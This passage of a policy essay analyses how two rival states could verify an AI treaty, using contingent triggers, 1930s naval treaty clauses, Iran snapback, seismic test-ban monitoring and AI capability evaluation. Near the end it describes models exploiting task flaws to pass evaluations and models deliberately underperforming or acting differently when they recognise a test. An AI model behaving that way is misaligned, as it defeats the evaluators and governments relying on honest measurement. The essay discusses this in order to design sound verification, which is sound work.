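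Whether a lax standard can be undone therefore depends mainly on how much warning there would be that secret progress could be decisive. If capability rises slowly and shows up in declared models first, a lax standard stays reversible for years. If most of the rise comes in the last few months, as in Gan's takeoff model, a lax standard may seem reversible until shortly before it becomes irreversible.

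Strict rules could also delay that evidence. The MIRI draft would stop frontier training and restrict research, so nobody would build the models whose behaviour might show that the fear was exaggerated. Without that evidence, A and B would never relax the rules, and they would bear the full 40 in both cases. The thresholds would again be 80 and 46 per cent, this time because the option to loosen would be worthless. Supporters of a halt could fairly reply that building the models to get this evidence would be dangerous.

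The risk of losing the treaty can outweigh everything else. Suppose failed talks lead to a race that each state has an even chance of losing, and that the expected cost of this race is 100 if a lead is decisive. If a lead is decisive and *q* is 0.1, starting lax has an expected cost of 50. Demanding strict inspection costs 40 if the rival accepts, but its expected cost exceeds 50 once the chance of refusal is above one in six. The demand is then worse than starting lax, even for a government that is certain a lead would be decisive. With a *q* of 0.5, demanding strict inspection is better for the same government up to a 77 per cent chance of refusal.

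These figures are for a standard that is strict or lax throughout, but a treaty's strictness can vary. The search for chips has to start on the first day in any case, and it reveals fairly little. Reading a laboratory's training records reveals a great deal that can't be made secret again, and inspectors can delay it at less risk if they know where the chips are. So A and B could keep the records closed until evidence of capability justified opening them.

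## Can states that disagree about takeoff sign the same treaty?

Holding back the most revealing inspections until evidence justifies them can also help two governments that will never agree on how likely a lead is to be decisive. Suppose A puts the chance at 80 per cent and B puts it at 2 per cent. Given the losses assumed in the running case, A wants the strict standard because it expects the lax one to end in disaster, while B wants the lax standard because it expects strict inspection to do it eleven times as much harm. More talking may not help, since both sides' experts have probably read the same papers.

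States that disagree about takeoff could still sign the same treaty if it included a contingent term, a provision that applies only if a stated event occurs. The treaty would start lax and become strict if the agreed event occurred. State B would accept strict terms that it expects never to apply, and State A would be protected in the case it fears.

### A bet instead of an argument

Business negotiators make deals like this when they disagree about the future. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who promises to finish an extension in two months and a customer who doubts it. They can agree on a 5 per cent bonus for finishing on time and a 5 per cent penalty for finishing late.

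Suppose the job costs $100,000, the builder thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, and the customer thinks he has a 40 per cent chance. The builder then expects to gain $4,000 from the bet and the customer $1,000, so both want to sign even though they can't both be right. A builder who was lying about his schedule would turn the bet down, so the customer learns something from a refusal.

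Negotiators often miss such deals. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that people are most likely to find them when they treat their differences as a problem to solve, and less likely when their concerns about the relationship and accountability are out of balance. A diplomat with a hostile counterpart and a watchful legislature at home may well have that imbalance. A and B also have no court to make the loser honor the bet, which causes most of the difficulties with contingent terms between states.

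### What each side saves

If the trigger is perfect, a contingent term gives each state the same loss as starting with lax verification and learning in time whether a lead is decisive. That loss is 1 if a lead is not decisive and 41 if it is.

| Terms | A's expected cost (80% decisive) | B's expected cost (2% decisive) |
|---|---|---|
| Lax throughout | 105 | 3.6 |
| Middle throughout | 44 | 5 |
| Strict throughout | 40 | 40 |
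| Lax until the trigger, then strict | 33 | 1.8 |

Both states prefer the last row to any fixed standard. A's expected loss falls by 7 because A avoids strict inspection in the one case in five where it would be wasted. B's falls by 1.8 because B, though sceptical, is not completely sure. B expects the strict terms to add a loss of 0.8 (2 per cent of 40) and remove an expected loss of 2.6 from its rival's cheating.

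The term doesn't depend on these particular beliefs. For a state that puts the chance of decisiveness at *p*, its expected loss is 1 + 40*p*, which is lower than that of any fixed standard whenever *p* is above zero and below 97.5 per cent. A and B would therefore want it even if they agreed on the odds, and neither has to persuade the other or reveal its estimate. Their disagreement matters because it rules out the fixed standards.

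### How often the trigger can be wrong

All this assumes a perfect trigger. If the trigger comes too late in a decisive case, or never comes, the loss is 131 units instead of 41. This raises A's expected loss by 72 units (0.8 × 90) times the chance that the trigger fails in a decisive case. If that chance is more than about 10 per cent, the added loss outweighs A's saving of 7 units, and A would do better to insist on strict inspection from the start.

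B worries about the opposite error. If the trigger is met when a lead is not decisive, it costs 40 and brings no benefit. B thinks a lead is not decisive in 98 per cent of cases, so its saving of 1.8 disappears if the trigger is wrongly met in about 5 per cent of them.

The table gives the same limits for other beliefs, taking each error on its own.

| State's estimate that a lead would be decisive | Cheapest fixed standard | Contingent term | Late triggers it can tolerate | False triggers it can tolerate |
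|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6 | 1.8 | any number | 5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5 | 44% | 11% |
| 50% | 29 | 21 | 18% | 40% |
| 80% | 40 | 33 | 10% | 88% |
| 95% | 40 | 39 | 1% | 50% |

Governments that are unsure whether secret progress would be decisive are easy to satisfy, but those that are nearly certain either way are hard. A government that shared MIRI's view of the danger could hardly accept a contingent term, which applies only after a trigger, because it could not tolerate the trigger coming late in more than about one in a hundred of the cases where secret progress is decisive.

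When both errors can happen, A and B can together tolerate late triggers in about 9 per cent of decisive cases and false ones in about 4 per cent of the rest. These limits are hard to meet. Suppose the evidence is a single test score that follows a bell curve, with a higher average if a lead would be decisive. To meet both limits, the two averages must be slightly more than three standard deviations apart. If they are only two apart, a trigger set high enough to be false in just 4 per cent of non-decisive cases will miss 40 per cent of decisive ones.

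The limits are looser if the alternative to the deal is a compromise on the middle standard, which may be realistic because neither state can impose its favourite standard on the other. A loses 44 and B loses 5 under that compromise, so A could tolerate late triggers in 15 per cent of decisive cases, and B could tolerate false ones in 8 per cent of the others. The limit on false triggers also loosens if a false tightening can be undone. If strict inspection causes B a loss of 15 at once and 2.5 for each year it lasts, undoing it after one year cuts B's loss from 40 to 17.5. B could then accept false triggers in about 10 per cent of cases, even when it compares the deal with the lax standard.

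### Battleships, 1936 to 1938

Naval powers tried contingent terms before the Second World War. The United States, France and Britain signed a treaty in London in March 1936 that limited new battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan, the rival they were most worried about, did not sign. Two of the treaty's clauses depended on what Japan did, according to the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

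The London naval treaty of 1936 limited guns to 14 inches in calibre, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty of 1922 had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937. Early that year Britain prepared to tell Japan that it risked being the only power to oppose the smaller gun, according to *500.A15A5/851a*, a telegram from Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state. On 27 March Japan declined to accept the 14-inch limit, as Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70*).

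The limit rose to 16 inches without any need for a ruling, because the trigger was a date and Japan's own reply. The United States announced in July that its two new battleships would carry 16-inch guns, "with the greatest reluctance", according to Papers Past's *Mounting Big Guns*. Despite the clear trigger, Winston Churchill and other members of parliament complained that Britain had committed itself to 14-inch guns while other countries were building bigger ones, according to Papers Past's *Sixteen-Inch Guns*.

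The other clause, known as the escalator clause, applied when a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits. Any party could then decide for itself that it needed to exceed them too, and notify the others. The parties would consult to keep the departures as small as possible, and after three months each was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

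By January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo was reporting two Japanese battleships well over the 35,000-ton limit. According to an essay on NavWeaps, the British, French and German attachés guessed 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed the limit. On 5 February the three treaty powers asked Japan for information. Britain's note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), warned that without a satisfactory answer by 20 February it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was exceeding the limits. Japan refused a week after the request.

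The Americans then argued about whether the trigger had been met. Moffat's State Department memorandum, *500.A15A5 Construction/128*, records that the navy wanted to use the escalator clause. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, thought nobody could certify what Japan was building. He preferred a weaker clause about changed circumstances, which would have freed only the current year's building programme. Hull (1938), in *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" but went along with the escalator clause. In *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, he suggested saying that Japan's silence left the parties no alternative but to believe the reports.

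Hull also wanted no new ceiling. At the first consultation in April, British officials insisted that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none, the American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, reported in *500.A15A5 Construction/154*. Washington eventually offered 45,000 tons and refused to go lower. The three powers signed on 30 June, and the British naval minister told parliament that the figure was higher than his government had wanted (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2*, 1938).

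They were right about Japan. It had laid the keel of the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020), three months before the diplomats sent their notes. The finished ship had 18.1-inch guns, and The Japan Times' *The stuff of legend* (2005) gives its displacement as 65,500 tons. But the evidence stayed poor for years. In October 1942, according to NavWeaps, American naval intelligence put the ships at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns. The Americans had abandoned the limits because of these ships, but ships matching that estimate would have complied with them.

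This precedent is only partly encouraging for A and B. Within five months of questioning Japan, three governments used a contingent term on weak evidence and still kept a limit of some kind. They could do so because the clause only released them from their own promises. The U.S. State Department had earlier accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of whether to use a similar clause in a 1930 treaty, which was tolerable for the same reason. But B could not let A be the sole judge of when foreign inspectors enter B's laboratories.

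### Sanctions that came back by themselves

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the United Nations lifted sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 let any participant in the deal complain of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the sanctions returned automatically, which diplomats call snapback.

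Normally a permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under snapback, sanctions returned unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore sanctions alone, so in effect the complaining state decided whether the trigger had been met.

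Both attempts to use the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal, which restores UN sanctions, were disputed. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to invoke the clause in 2020. Most Security Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and the sanctions stayed lifted. Britain, France and Germany invoked the clause in August 2025, about six years after Iran began exceeding the limits on enrichment and weeks before the clause was due to expire. The sanctions returned at the end of September, though Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid.

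Snapback therefore solved the problem of a blocked vote, but it couldn't force anyone to use it promptly or every government to recognise the result. It also restored only the measures other countries take against Iran. Inspections had largely stopped after Israeli and American air strikes that June, and no automatic clause could bring the inspectors back without Iran's cooperation.

### Refusing once the trigger is met

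A and B need that kind of cooperation, but B may have honest reasons to withhold it. Suppose the trigger comes too late in 9 per cent of decisive cases and is met falsely in 4 per cent of the others, which are about the highest error rates both states would accept. When the trigger is met, A becomes 99 per cent sure that a lead would be decisive. B, which started at 2 per cent, rises only to about 32 per cent, because it thought decisive cases were so rare that most alarms would be false. At that estimate, B expects to lose about 20 under the middle standard and 40 under the strict one. B would ask to renegotiate, even though it signed in good faith and the trigger worked as designed.

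One remedy is for each state to deposit something valuable, such as money or chips, in a third country and forfeit it if it refuses. In this example the deposit would have to be worth more than 20 units. It can deter a sceptical government from refusing, but not one that refuses because its own secret project is about to win, since that government could gain up to 50 units and would hardly need its deposit back. The deposit is also at risk if the country holding it isn't secure.

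Installing the inspection equipment beforehand makes refusal harder to disguise. If B has to admit technicians after the trigger, it can stall for months over visas and site plans. B has to disconnect sealed monitors that are already there if it wants to refuse inspection, and A will know that day.

But the equipment may cost more than the bargain saves. With the earlier guess of 6 units per state, A's expected cost rises from 33 to 39 and B's from 1.8 to 7.8. B would then prefer the lax standard, and A's remaining saving of 1 is too small to compensate B. If the alternative is the middle standard, the deal still works if A pays at least 2.8 of B's 6 units and a unit is worth the same to both states. It seems reasonable for the worried state to pay more for protection it values more, though its legislature may object to buying equipment for a rival.

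### Tampering with the trigger

A contingent contract can be risky for the side that knows less, as the Program on Negotiation article also points out. B may readily accept strict terms because it knows how to keep the trigger from being met, for instance by submitting weak models for testing and keeping its best ones in-house. A might rush out an alarming result to trigger rules that hurt B more.

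If the trigger is accurate, neither state has much reason to manipulate it in advance. If B could keep the trigger from ever being met, the lax standard would stay in place, and B expects to lose 3.6 under that standard instead of 1.8 with the trigger. If A brought in the strict standard at once, it would lose 41 instead of an expected 33. The temptation to manipulate the trigger grows as its error rates rise. At the error rates above, the trigger barely reduces B's expected loss, so B would give up almost nothing by suppressing it. A state that is already cheating will want to suppress the trigger however accurate it is.

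The naval treaty partly guarded against a party creating its own excuse. Under the clause on changed circumstances, another party's building within the limits did not count as a change. Similarly, under an AI treaty, a result that one side had produced alone could be excluded until the other side's experts had reproduced it, though this would cause some delay.

To guard against concealment, the parties can agree that the stricter standard applies automatically if a state doesn't deliver its test results on time. Britain treated silence in much the same way in its 1938 note. But the Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* warned at the time that if Britain and America assumed the worst and built larger ships, Japan would have to build them too, whether or not it had meant to. Extra inspections are a much safer response to silence than larger battleships, because a state that was hiding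 nothing can tolerate them for a few months.

### Arguing about whether it was met

The two naval clauses suggest that a trigger that is easy to agree on is seldom closely tied to the danger. Nobody disputed that Japan had rejected the 14-inch limit by the deadline. The Americans were really worried about the size of ships under construction, which they couldn't settle even among themselves. For AI, a date or a published test score would be easy to check, but either might be weak evidence of whether a secret lead would be decisive, so a trigger based on it could easily produce more than the 5 per cent of false triggers that B can tolerate.

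Reversing the default, so that the stricter standard applies unless both states agree to stop it, would at least let inspectors work while the states argued. B could still reject the trigger as invalid, as Iran rejected the return of sanctions, and refuse to admit inspectors. A would then have only the deposit, the disconnected monitors as evidence, and the freedom to resume training.

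## Whose capability evidence would both sides trust?

If A's own experts run the test that triggers strict inspection, B can turn the inspectors away and say that A rigged the test. B's sceptics may even believe this. The two states therefore need a measurement of AI capability that neither can easily dismiss, and must agree on it before anyone knows which state the result will hurt.

The two sides would have to agree on the method in advance, including how to score doubtful cases. Each side must be able to check the data, and neither should be able to push the result up or down. The measurement should also reveal little except the answer. That requirement conflicts with the others, because the more A sees of B's models, the harder it is for B to misrepresent them, but the more A learns from them. Daley wants monitoring that uses technical means to separate the answer from everything else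 and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work for AI against a hostile state.

### Twenty years of practice on earthquakes

Seismologists from rival states once developed a measurement of this kind through the Group of Scientific Experts, which the United Nations disarmament conference in Geneva set up in July 1976 at Sweden's suggestion. The group's job was to work out how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events, in order to verify a future ban on underground nuclear tests. It did not have to decide whether there should be a ban or whether anyone had cheated.

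A Swede chaired the group throughout, and the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all 20 years. Much of the inside account comes from *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked there. The group adopted every report, data format and procedure unanimously, according to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*. Requiring unanimity must have slowed the group down, but it also meant no member could later claim to have opposed the method.

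Under the group's first design, in 1978, more than 50 observatories would routinely share a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send full recordings only on request, for events of particular interest. This kept disclosure low, though the telegraph links of the time couldn't have carried much more. The Soviet Union and its allies were cautious about sharing more until July 1986, when the Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, spoke in favour of exchanging full recordings.

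The group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials. In the first, in late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent basic readings to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The second ran for 42 days in the spring of 1991. Sixty stations in 34 countries took part, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data, as the group reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that August. Soviet, American and Chinese experts attended the session that reviewed the results.

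The four centres often disagreed. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final lists appeared in all four centres' reports, and 60 per cent appeared in at least three. The seismologists were following procedures they had written together, and no one was being accused of anything. North and Stead recall that reconciling the four sets of results was very complex, and the group concluded that a single centre would be better. The experience of 1991 suggests that if A and B each calculated a result separately, in the hope of trusting it more, they would mostly get two results to argue about.

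The third trial, which began full operation in January 1995, used one centre, in Arlington. About 50 people worked there, and the United States paid most of the estimated $30 million annual cost. Visitors from over 30 countries helped to develop, run or evaluate the centre. It also distributed the raw data, so participants could redo the analysis at home. In May 1996 two teams at the centre analysed the same data independently, and their lists of events differed mainly over those so weak that the system could barely detect them. This result isn't directly comparable with the 1991 trial's, because both teams worked in one building with the same software. Even so, A and B would want a result like this, because the teams disagreed mainly about marginal cases.

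### What the seismologists could and couldn't settle

The group's chairman, Ola Dahlman, reviewed its work in a speech on 29 August 1996, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996). The monitoring system in the draft test ban treaty followed the concept his group had developed and tested. He credited this partly to the group having only two mandates in 20 years, both broad and long-term, which let the scientists work without interruption. He also said that paper studies were not enough and that the experiments taught the group things it could not have learned otherwise.

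Dahlman acknowledged that the group made slow progress for years because there was no realistic prospect of a ban, and he thought real progress required political will. North and Stead add that rapid political change after the second trial removed long-standing objections to sharing continuous recordings. The Soviet Union no longer existed by the time one centre in the United States was handling everyone's data. The precedent therefore shows that rivals can prepare a shared method while they distrust each other, but it is weaker evidence that they would have relied on it when that distrust was greatest.

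Agreement on the method did not lead to agreement on the treaty. At the meeting where Dahlman spoke, India's ambassador protested the circulation of the treaty text, on which the conference had not reached consensus. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty 12 days later by 158 votes to 3, but it still had not entered into force when Ringdal and colleagues finished their book in 2021.

The treaty also separates measurement from judgement. Its international staff collect and analyse signals, and each member state decides for itself whether an event was a violation. A and B could adopt this division in part. A joint technical body could certify that a model had passed a certain share of the agreed tasks, and A and B could set out the consequences in advance in their own treaty. If each state also had to decide whether the result was alarming enough, they would face the same kind of argument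 the Americans had in 1938 over whether Japan's battleships justified using the escalator clause.

### An accusation that came from the rocks

A separate dispute between Washington and Moscow shows how measurements made in good faith can mislead. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and for years Americans argued over whether the Soviets were exceeding the limit. The seismic waves from Kazakhstan looked too strong because the older, more stable rock there transmits an explosion's energy efficiently, while the rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of it. Anyone who judged Soviet tests by American experience would greatly overestimate their yield.

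In 1988 the American and Soviet governments each set off an explosion at their own test site while the other side's instruments measured it close up. Ringdal and colleagues report that the two explosions were similar in size, but that a Norwegian station recorded magnitudes of 5.1 for the American one and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Because magnitude is logarithmic, the ground motion differed by a factor of about 60. The researchers write that no sign of the controversy remained afterwards. They also give some of the credit to their own institute, which had found that another type of seismic wave gave more accurate estimates.

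Access to a case where both sides knew the right answer helped the Americans correct their mistake. More recordings of the same kind would only have made them more confident in it. An AI test needs similar calibration, because a score that indicates danger in one country's models may not indicate it in models that another country has trained differently.

### Models are harder to measure than explosions

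Seismic waves cross borders, so A can record them without B's permission, and daily earthquakes give both sides neutral events to practise on. A private AI model sends out no such signal. The nearest equivalent to an earthquake is a published model that anyone can download. Experts from A and B could run the same tests on it, compare their scores and find out why they differ, without revealing any secrets.

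Testing the rival's private models is much harder. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties: making sure the inspectors have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and finding tests that work. A trusted execution environment could help with the first two. This is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. B's model could answer A's test questions there, and inspectors could check that the same model runs in B's everyday services. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and that the science of testing is too young to measure many important properties even if the security problems are solved.

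METR's time horizon, the best-known single measure, has two problems. METR's present set of tasks has a ceiling of about 16 hours, and models can cheat by using a flaw in a task to pass without doing the work. One model in 2026 had a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 if it counted as success. At a doubling time of four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. In the earlier example, with a trigger at 21 hours and a danger level of 170, the strict count would leave the trigger unmet and the generous one would put the model well past the danger level. Both sides could accept every recorded fact about the test and still disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

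Chance is a smaller problem. Suppose a model at a safe level passes 40 per cent of the agreed tasks and a model at the trigger level passes 60 per cent. About 60 independent tasks would then distinguish them within the error rates that A and B can both accept, roughly 9 per cent for late triggers and 4 per cent for false ones. Repeated testing requires more tasks, because every round could produce a false result. With a round every three months for ten years, the chance of a false result must be about one in a thousand per round, which takes about 120 tasks each time.

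If each task is a month of skilled work and people have to complete each one once to show how long it takes, 120 tasks require about ten working years. Two large states could supply that much labor, though the amount isn't trivial. They would also need new tasks for each round, since a developer could train its model on old ones.

Deliberate failure is much more serious. If a model that could pass 60 per cent of the tasks fails a third of those on purpose, it scores 40 per cent and looks safe, and adding more tasks won't expose it. Its developer might train it to do this, or the model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently without anyone intending it. The best protection is probably to let the side that expects a high score try to get one. A's experts would have time with B's model, inside a sealed system, to improve its instructions and tools or train it further on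 similar tasks. B's experts, who want to keep the score down, would check for cheating, so each side would look for errors that the other has a reason to overlook.

### Who would run the tests

Companies know the most about their own models, but a rival has little reason to believe what they publish. They self-report how much research AI has taken over, and may want to impress investors with a high figure or calm regulators with a low one. A Chinese official would have to trust both an American company and an American evaluator to accept even METR's censored report on Anthropic, because neither would let him check what was censored.

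National AI security institutes have more standing, but they mostly test models from their own side's companies. Several of them cooperate through an international network that was founded in 2024 and does not include China. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, lists member institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

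The network is doing some of what the seismologists did. Its third joint exercise tested AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The participants that AISI names include neither the United States nor China, so the exercise is little evidence of how testing between rivals would go. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to make results comparable, how to draw out a model's full ability and what records to keep. Canada's institute separately argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding dangerous details. A and B could use most of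 this, but B would presumably want to rewrite at least part of any rules that countries friendly to A had written without B.

China's internet regulator and other organisations made their own proposal in July 2026, calling for international cooperation on AI agents, including common standards and safety measures (CADE, *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, 2026). A common standard for how agents connect to one another would not test how capable they are. But both camps are now writing standards for agents, so agents would be a natural place to start comparing methods.

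Many states back the International AI Safety Report. It reviews published research, which makes it useful for establishing what experts agree on. But it gives wide ranges where they disagree, and the parties to a treaty need to know whether a particular model exceeds a threshold.

Arms control offers some evidence about who should do the checking. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms from treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors did the checking 95 per cent of the time. Treaties among many states used an international body in nearly half of cases. The researchers argue that rivals find a neutral body's findings harder to dismiss as political. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, used the same database and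 found that international bodies ran only 21 per cent of all mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenging a suspected violator.

Both analyses came from a short research event, and 13 cases is a very small sample. They also record who did the inspections, but not whether anyone believed the results. For A and B, the precedent suggests having their own experts work side by side, perhaps with a chairman from a third country, as in Geneva. Recruiting these experts could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that an international inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company earns $500,000 to $3 million.

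### Chips, power and money

A and B could also monitor what goes into making models instead of testing the models themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global monitoring network that would use data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation first.

| Evidence | Why a rival might trust it | How quickly it arrives | Main source of error |
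|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of declared models | Both sides choose the tasks and see the scores | Within weeks, once the tasks exist | Models that hide their ability, or that nobody declares |
| Company reports on their own research | The company supplies the data, so there is little reason to | Whenever the company chooses | Exaggeration, omission and flattering definitions |
| Chip counts and shipments | Inspectors can recount, and other countries keep export records | Before training starts | Smuggled chips, and algorithms that get more from each chip |
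| Power use and heat | Each side can use its own satellites | Almost at once | Shows that chips are busy, but not what they are doing |
| Spending | Some companies publish audited accounts | Months later | Secret budgets, changing prices and money spent on customers |

As with seismology, each side can observe some of the other's hardware from outside. Chips and buildings also have to exist before anyone can train a model on them, so they give early warning. But hardware is only an input to capability, and better algorithms keep increasing what the same chips can produce.

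Daley adds that some models become more capable without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question. He calls training compute a workable warning indicator, not a measure of capability. Spending is an even less direct sign of capability, because a company can double its budget to serve more customers and a government can hide a project in its defence accounts.

Hardware data would therefore be a poor trigger for strict inspection but a good check on the tests. If B's chips could support much larger models than any it has submitted, inspectors should ask what B is using the chips for.

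### Which evidence could meet the limits

No measure in use today is good enough for the bargain between A and B. Changing the scoring rule can move METR's figure by more than the gap between the trigger and the danger level, a rival can't check company reports, and the same number of chips corresponds to a different level of capability each year. A jointly run test with a fixed scoring rule could do better. If several tests were used together, each one would not need to be as accurate.

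The stricter standard could apply when two out of three measures cross their thresholds. The measures might be a joint test of AI research skill, a joint test of attacks on well-defended computer networks, and an audited record of how fast each side's research is advancing with a fixed stock of chips. If their errors are independent, each measure could come too late in 18 per cent of decisive cases and give a false alarm in 12 per cent of the others over the life of the treaty, and the combination would still meet the limits of 9 and 4 per cent. Rates of 18 and 12 per cent are realistic targets for a young science, but 9 and 4 per cent from a single test probably aren't.

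As with layers of inspection, the danger is a shared fault. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one fault makes all three measures late, each can be late in no more than about 12 per cent of the remaining cases. If that chance is above 9 per cent, the measures are inadequate however accurate each one is otherwise. The most obvious shared fault is that a state leaves its best model out of all the tests. Joint testing therefore depends on the chip counts, whistleblowers and interviews that would reveal an undeclared model.

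Experts might also have chosen the wrong capability to measure. If that alone would make even a perfect measurement come too late in 6 per cent of decisive cases, measurement errors can be allowed to make it late in only about 3 per cent of the rest. Practice on published models can't reduce the risk of choosing the wrong capability, because that choice depends on what a capability would mean in a conflict.

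False triggers are easier to control than late ones. The parties can take a few weeks to repeat a surprising test with fresh tasks before they act on it, but nobody knows to repeat a test that wrongly came out safe. Joint evidence is therefore likely to satisfy B, which fears needless inspection, sooner than A, which fears a missed danger. A's tolerance for late triggers rises from 10 to 15 per cent if the alternative is the middle standard, and the higher limit looks easier to meet.

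Reaching either figure takes practice, and A and B don't have the two decades the seismologists had. The seismologists' group ran its first two trials more than six years apart, long enough for AI capability to double about 20 times at the recent pace. Daley recommends short cycles of testing that might begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises, with independent replication and agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave. A similar group for AI could report to the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, but scientists could compare their scores on a published model before diplomats agreed to a trigger.

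## Do states gain by misstating their beliefs about takeoff?

Joint tests can show A and B what a model can do, but not how much either government privately thinks a secret lead would be worth. B has good reason to lie about its estimate, but A needs to know it because the detection probability needed to deter B depends on how much B expects to gain.

Suppose B's leaders believe the chance of a decisive lead is 10 per cent but tell A it is 1 per cent. If A believes them and settles for a 44 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.56 × 5.9 − 0.44 × 2, or about 2.4 units, to B. Had they told the truth, A would have insisted on 76 per cent, and B would have expected to lose slightly by cheating. If B's leaders privately believe the chance is 50 per cent, the same lie makes cheating worth more than 13 units. The governments most confident of a decisive lead, which A most needs to identify,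 therefore gain the most by lying.

### Why words carry little

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments fight when both would do better to settle and avoid the damage of war. Part of his answer is that each side knows things the other doesn't and gains by misrepresenting them. In his model, one state decides how much to grab from another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. Letting the second state announce its intentions doesn't help, because if tough announcements led to smaller grabs, every state would make one, and the first state would learn nothing from it.

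His best-known example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warnings did little to change German minds, because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing.

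Two governments can also disagree honestly about takeoff, so a gap between their stated odds is only weak evidence that either is lying. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If A says 80 per cent and B says 2, one of them may have secret laboratory results, or one or both may be reasoning imperfectly about a hard question. Imperfect reasoning probably explains much of the gap, since independent experts with no treaty to negotiate also disagree widely.

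Statements can still be somewhat informative if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender, whose message does not itself affect either side's payoff, and a receiver who acts on that message. In the model, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

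Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, works through a simple version that fits A and B. Suppose B's real estimate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, all equally likely, and B wants A to act as if it were 10 points lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the figure A acts on and the figure that side wants. B can credibly say only whether its estimate is above or below 70 per cent, and A then acts on the midpoint of that range, 85 or 35.

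If B's estimate is 65, it would like A to act on 55. That is closer to 35 than to 85, so B says "below". If its estimate is 75, it would like A to act on 65, which is closer to 85, so it says "above". B tells the truth in both cases, because the only lie available would leave A acting on a number further from the one B wants. The upper range is narrower than the lower one, so A learns more when B says "above", which is an admission against B's interest.

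If B wanted A's estimate to be wrong by only 2 points, B could credibly tell A which of five ranges its belief fell in. If B wanted the error to be 25 points or more, A should ignore everything B said. Rivals who each hope to win probably want errors at least that large, although a shared fear of a race would bring their interests closer.

### Who gains from which story

A state that plans to cheat understates how decisive secret progress would be to get lax verification terms. Other states' incentives depend on whether they are ahead and what they want from the treaty.

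| Position | Reason to play decisiveness down | Reason to play it up |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to cheat | To get a lax standard | To persuade the rival to stop its own work |
| Ahead | To avoid limits, or an attack by a frightened rival | To freeze the race while it leads |
| Behind | To keep the freedom to catch up | To slow the leader, or get inspectors into its laboratories |

Daley explains that if a lead could last, early warning of a rival's progress makes the lead less valuable, so a state that expects to fall behind may welcome monitoring while the leader has little reason to join. Each might then describe the technology in a way that suits its position.

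Even a leader that doesn't plan to cheat may understate how decisive a lead would be, to avoid provoking an attack. Patell and Guest point out that fear of an American decisive advantage could tempt other states to attack first, whether or not such an advantage is technically possible. A follower can exaggerate the same fear to extract concessions. Since a state in any position in the table has reasons both to overstate and to understate decisiveness, A can't infer B's motive from B's statement.

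### A hole big enough to hide a bomb

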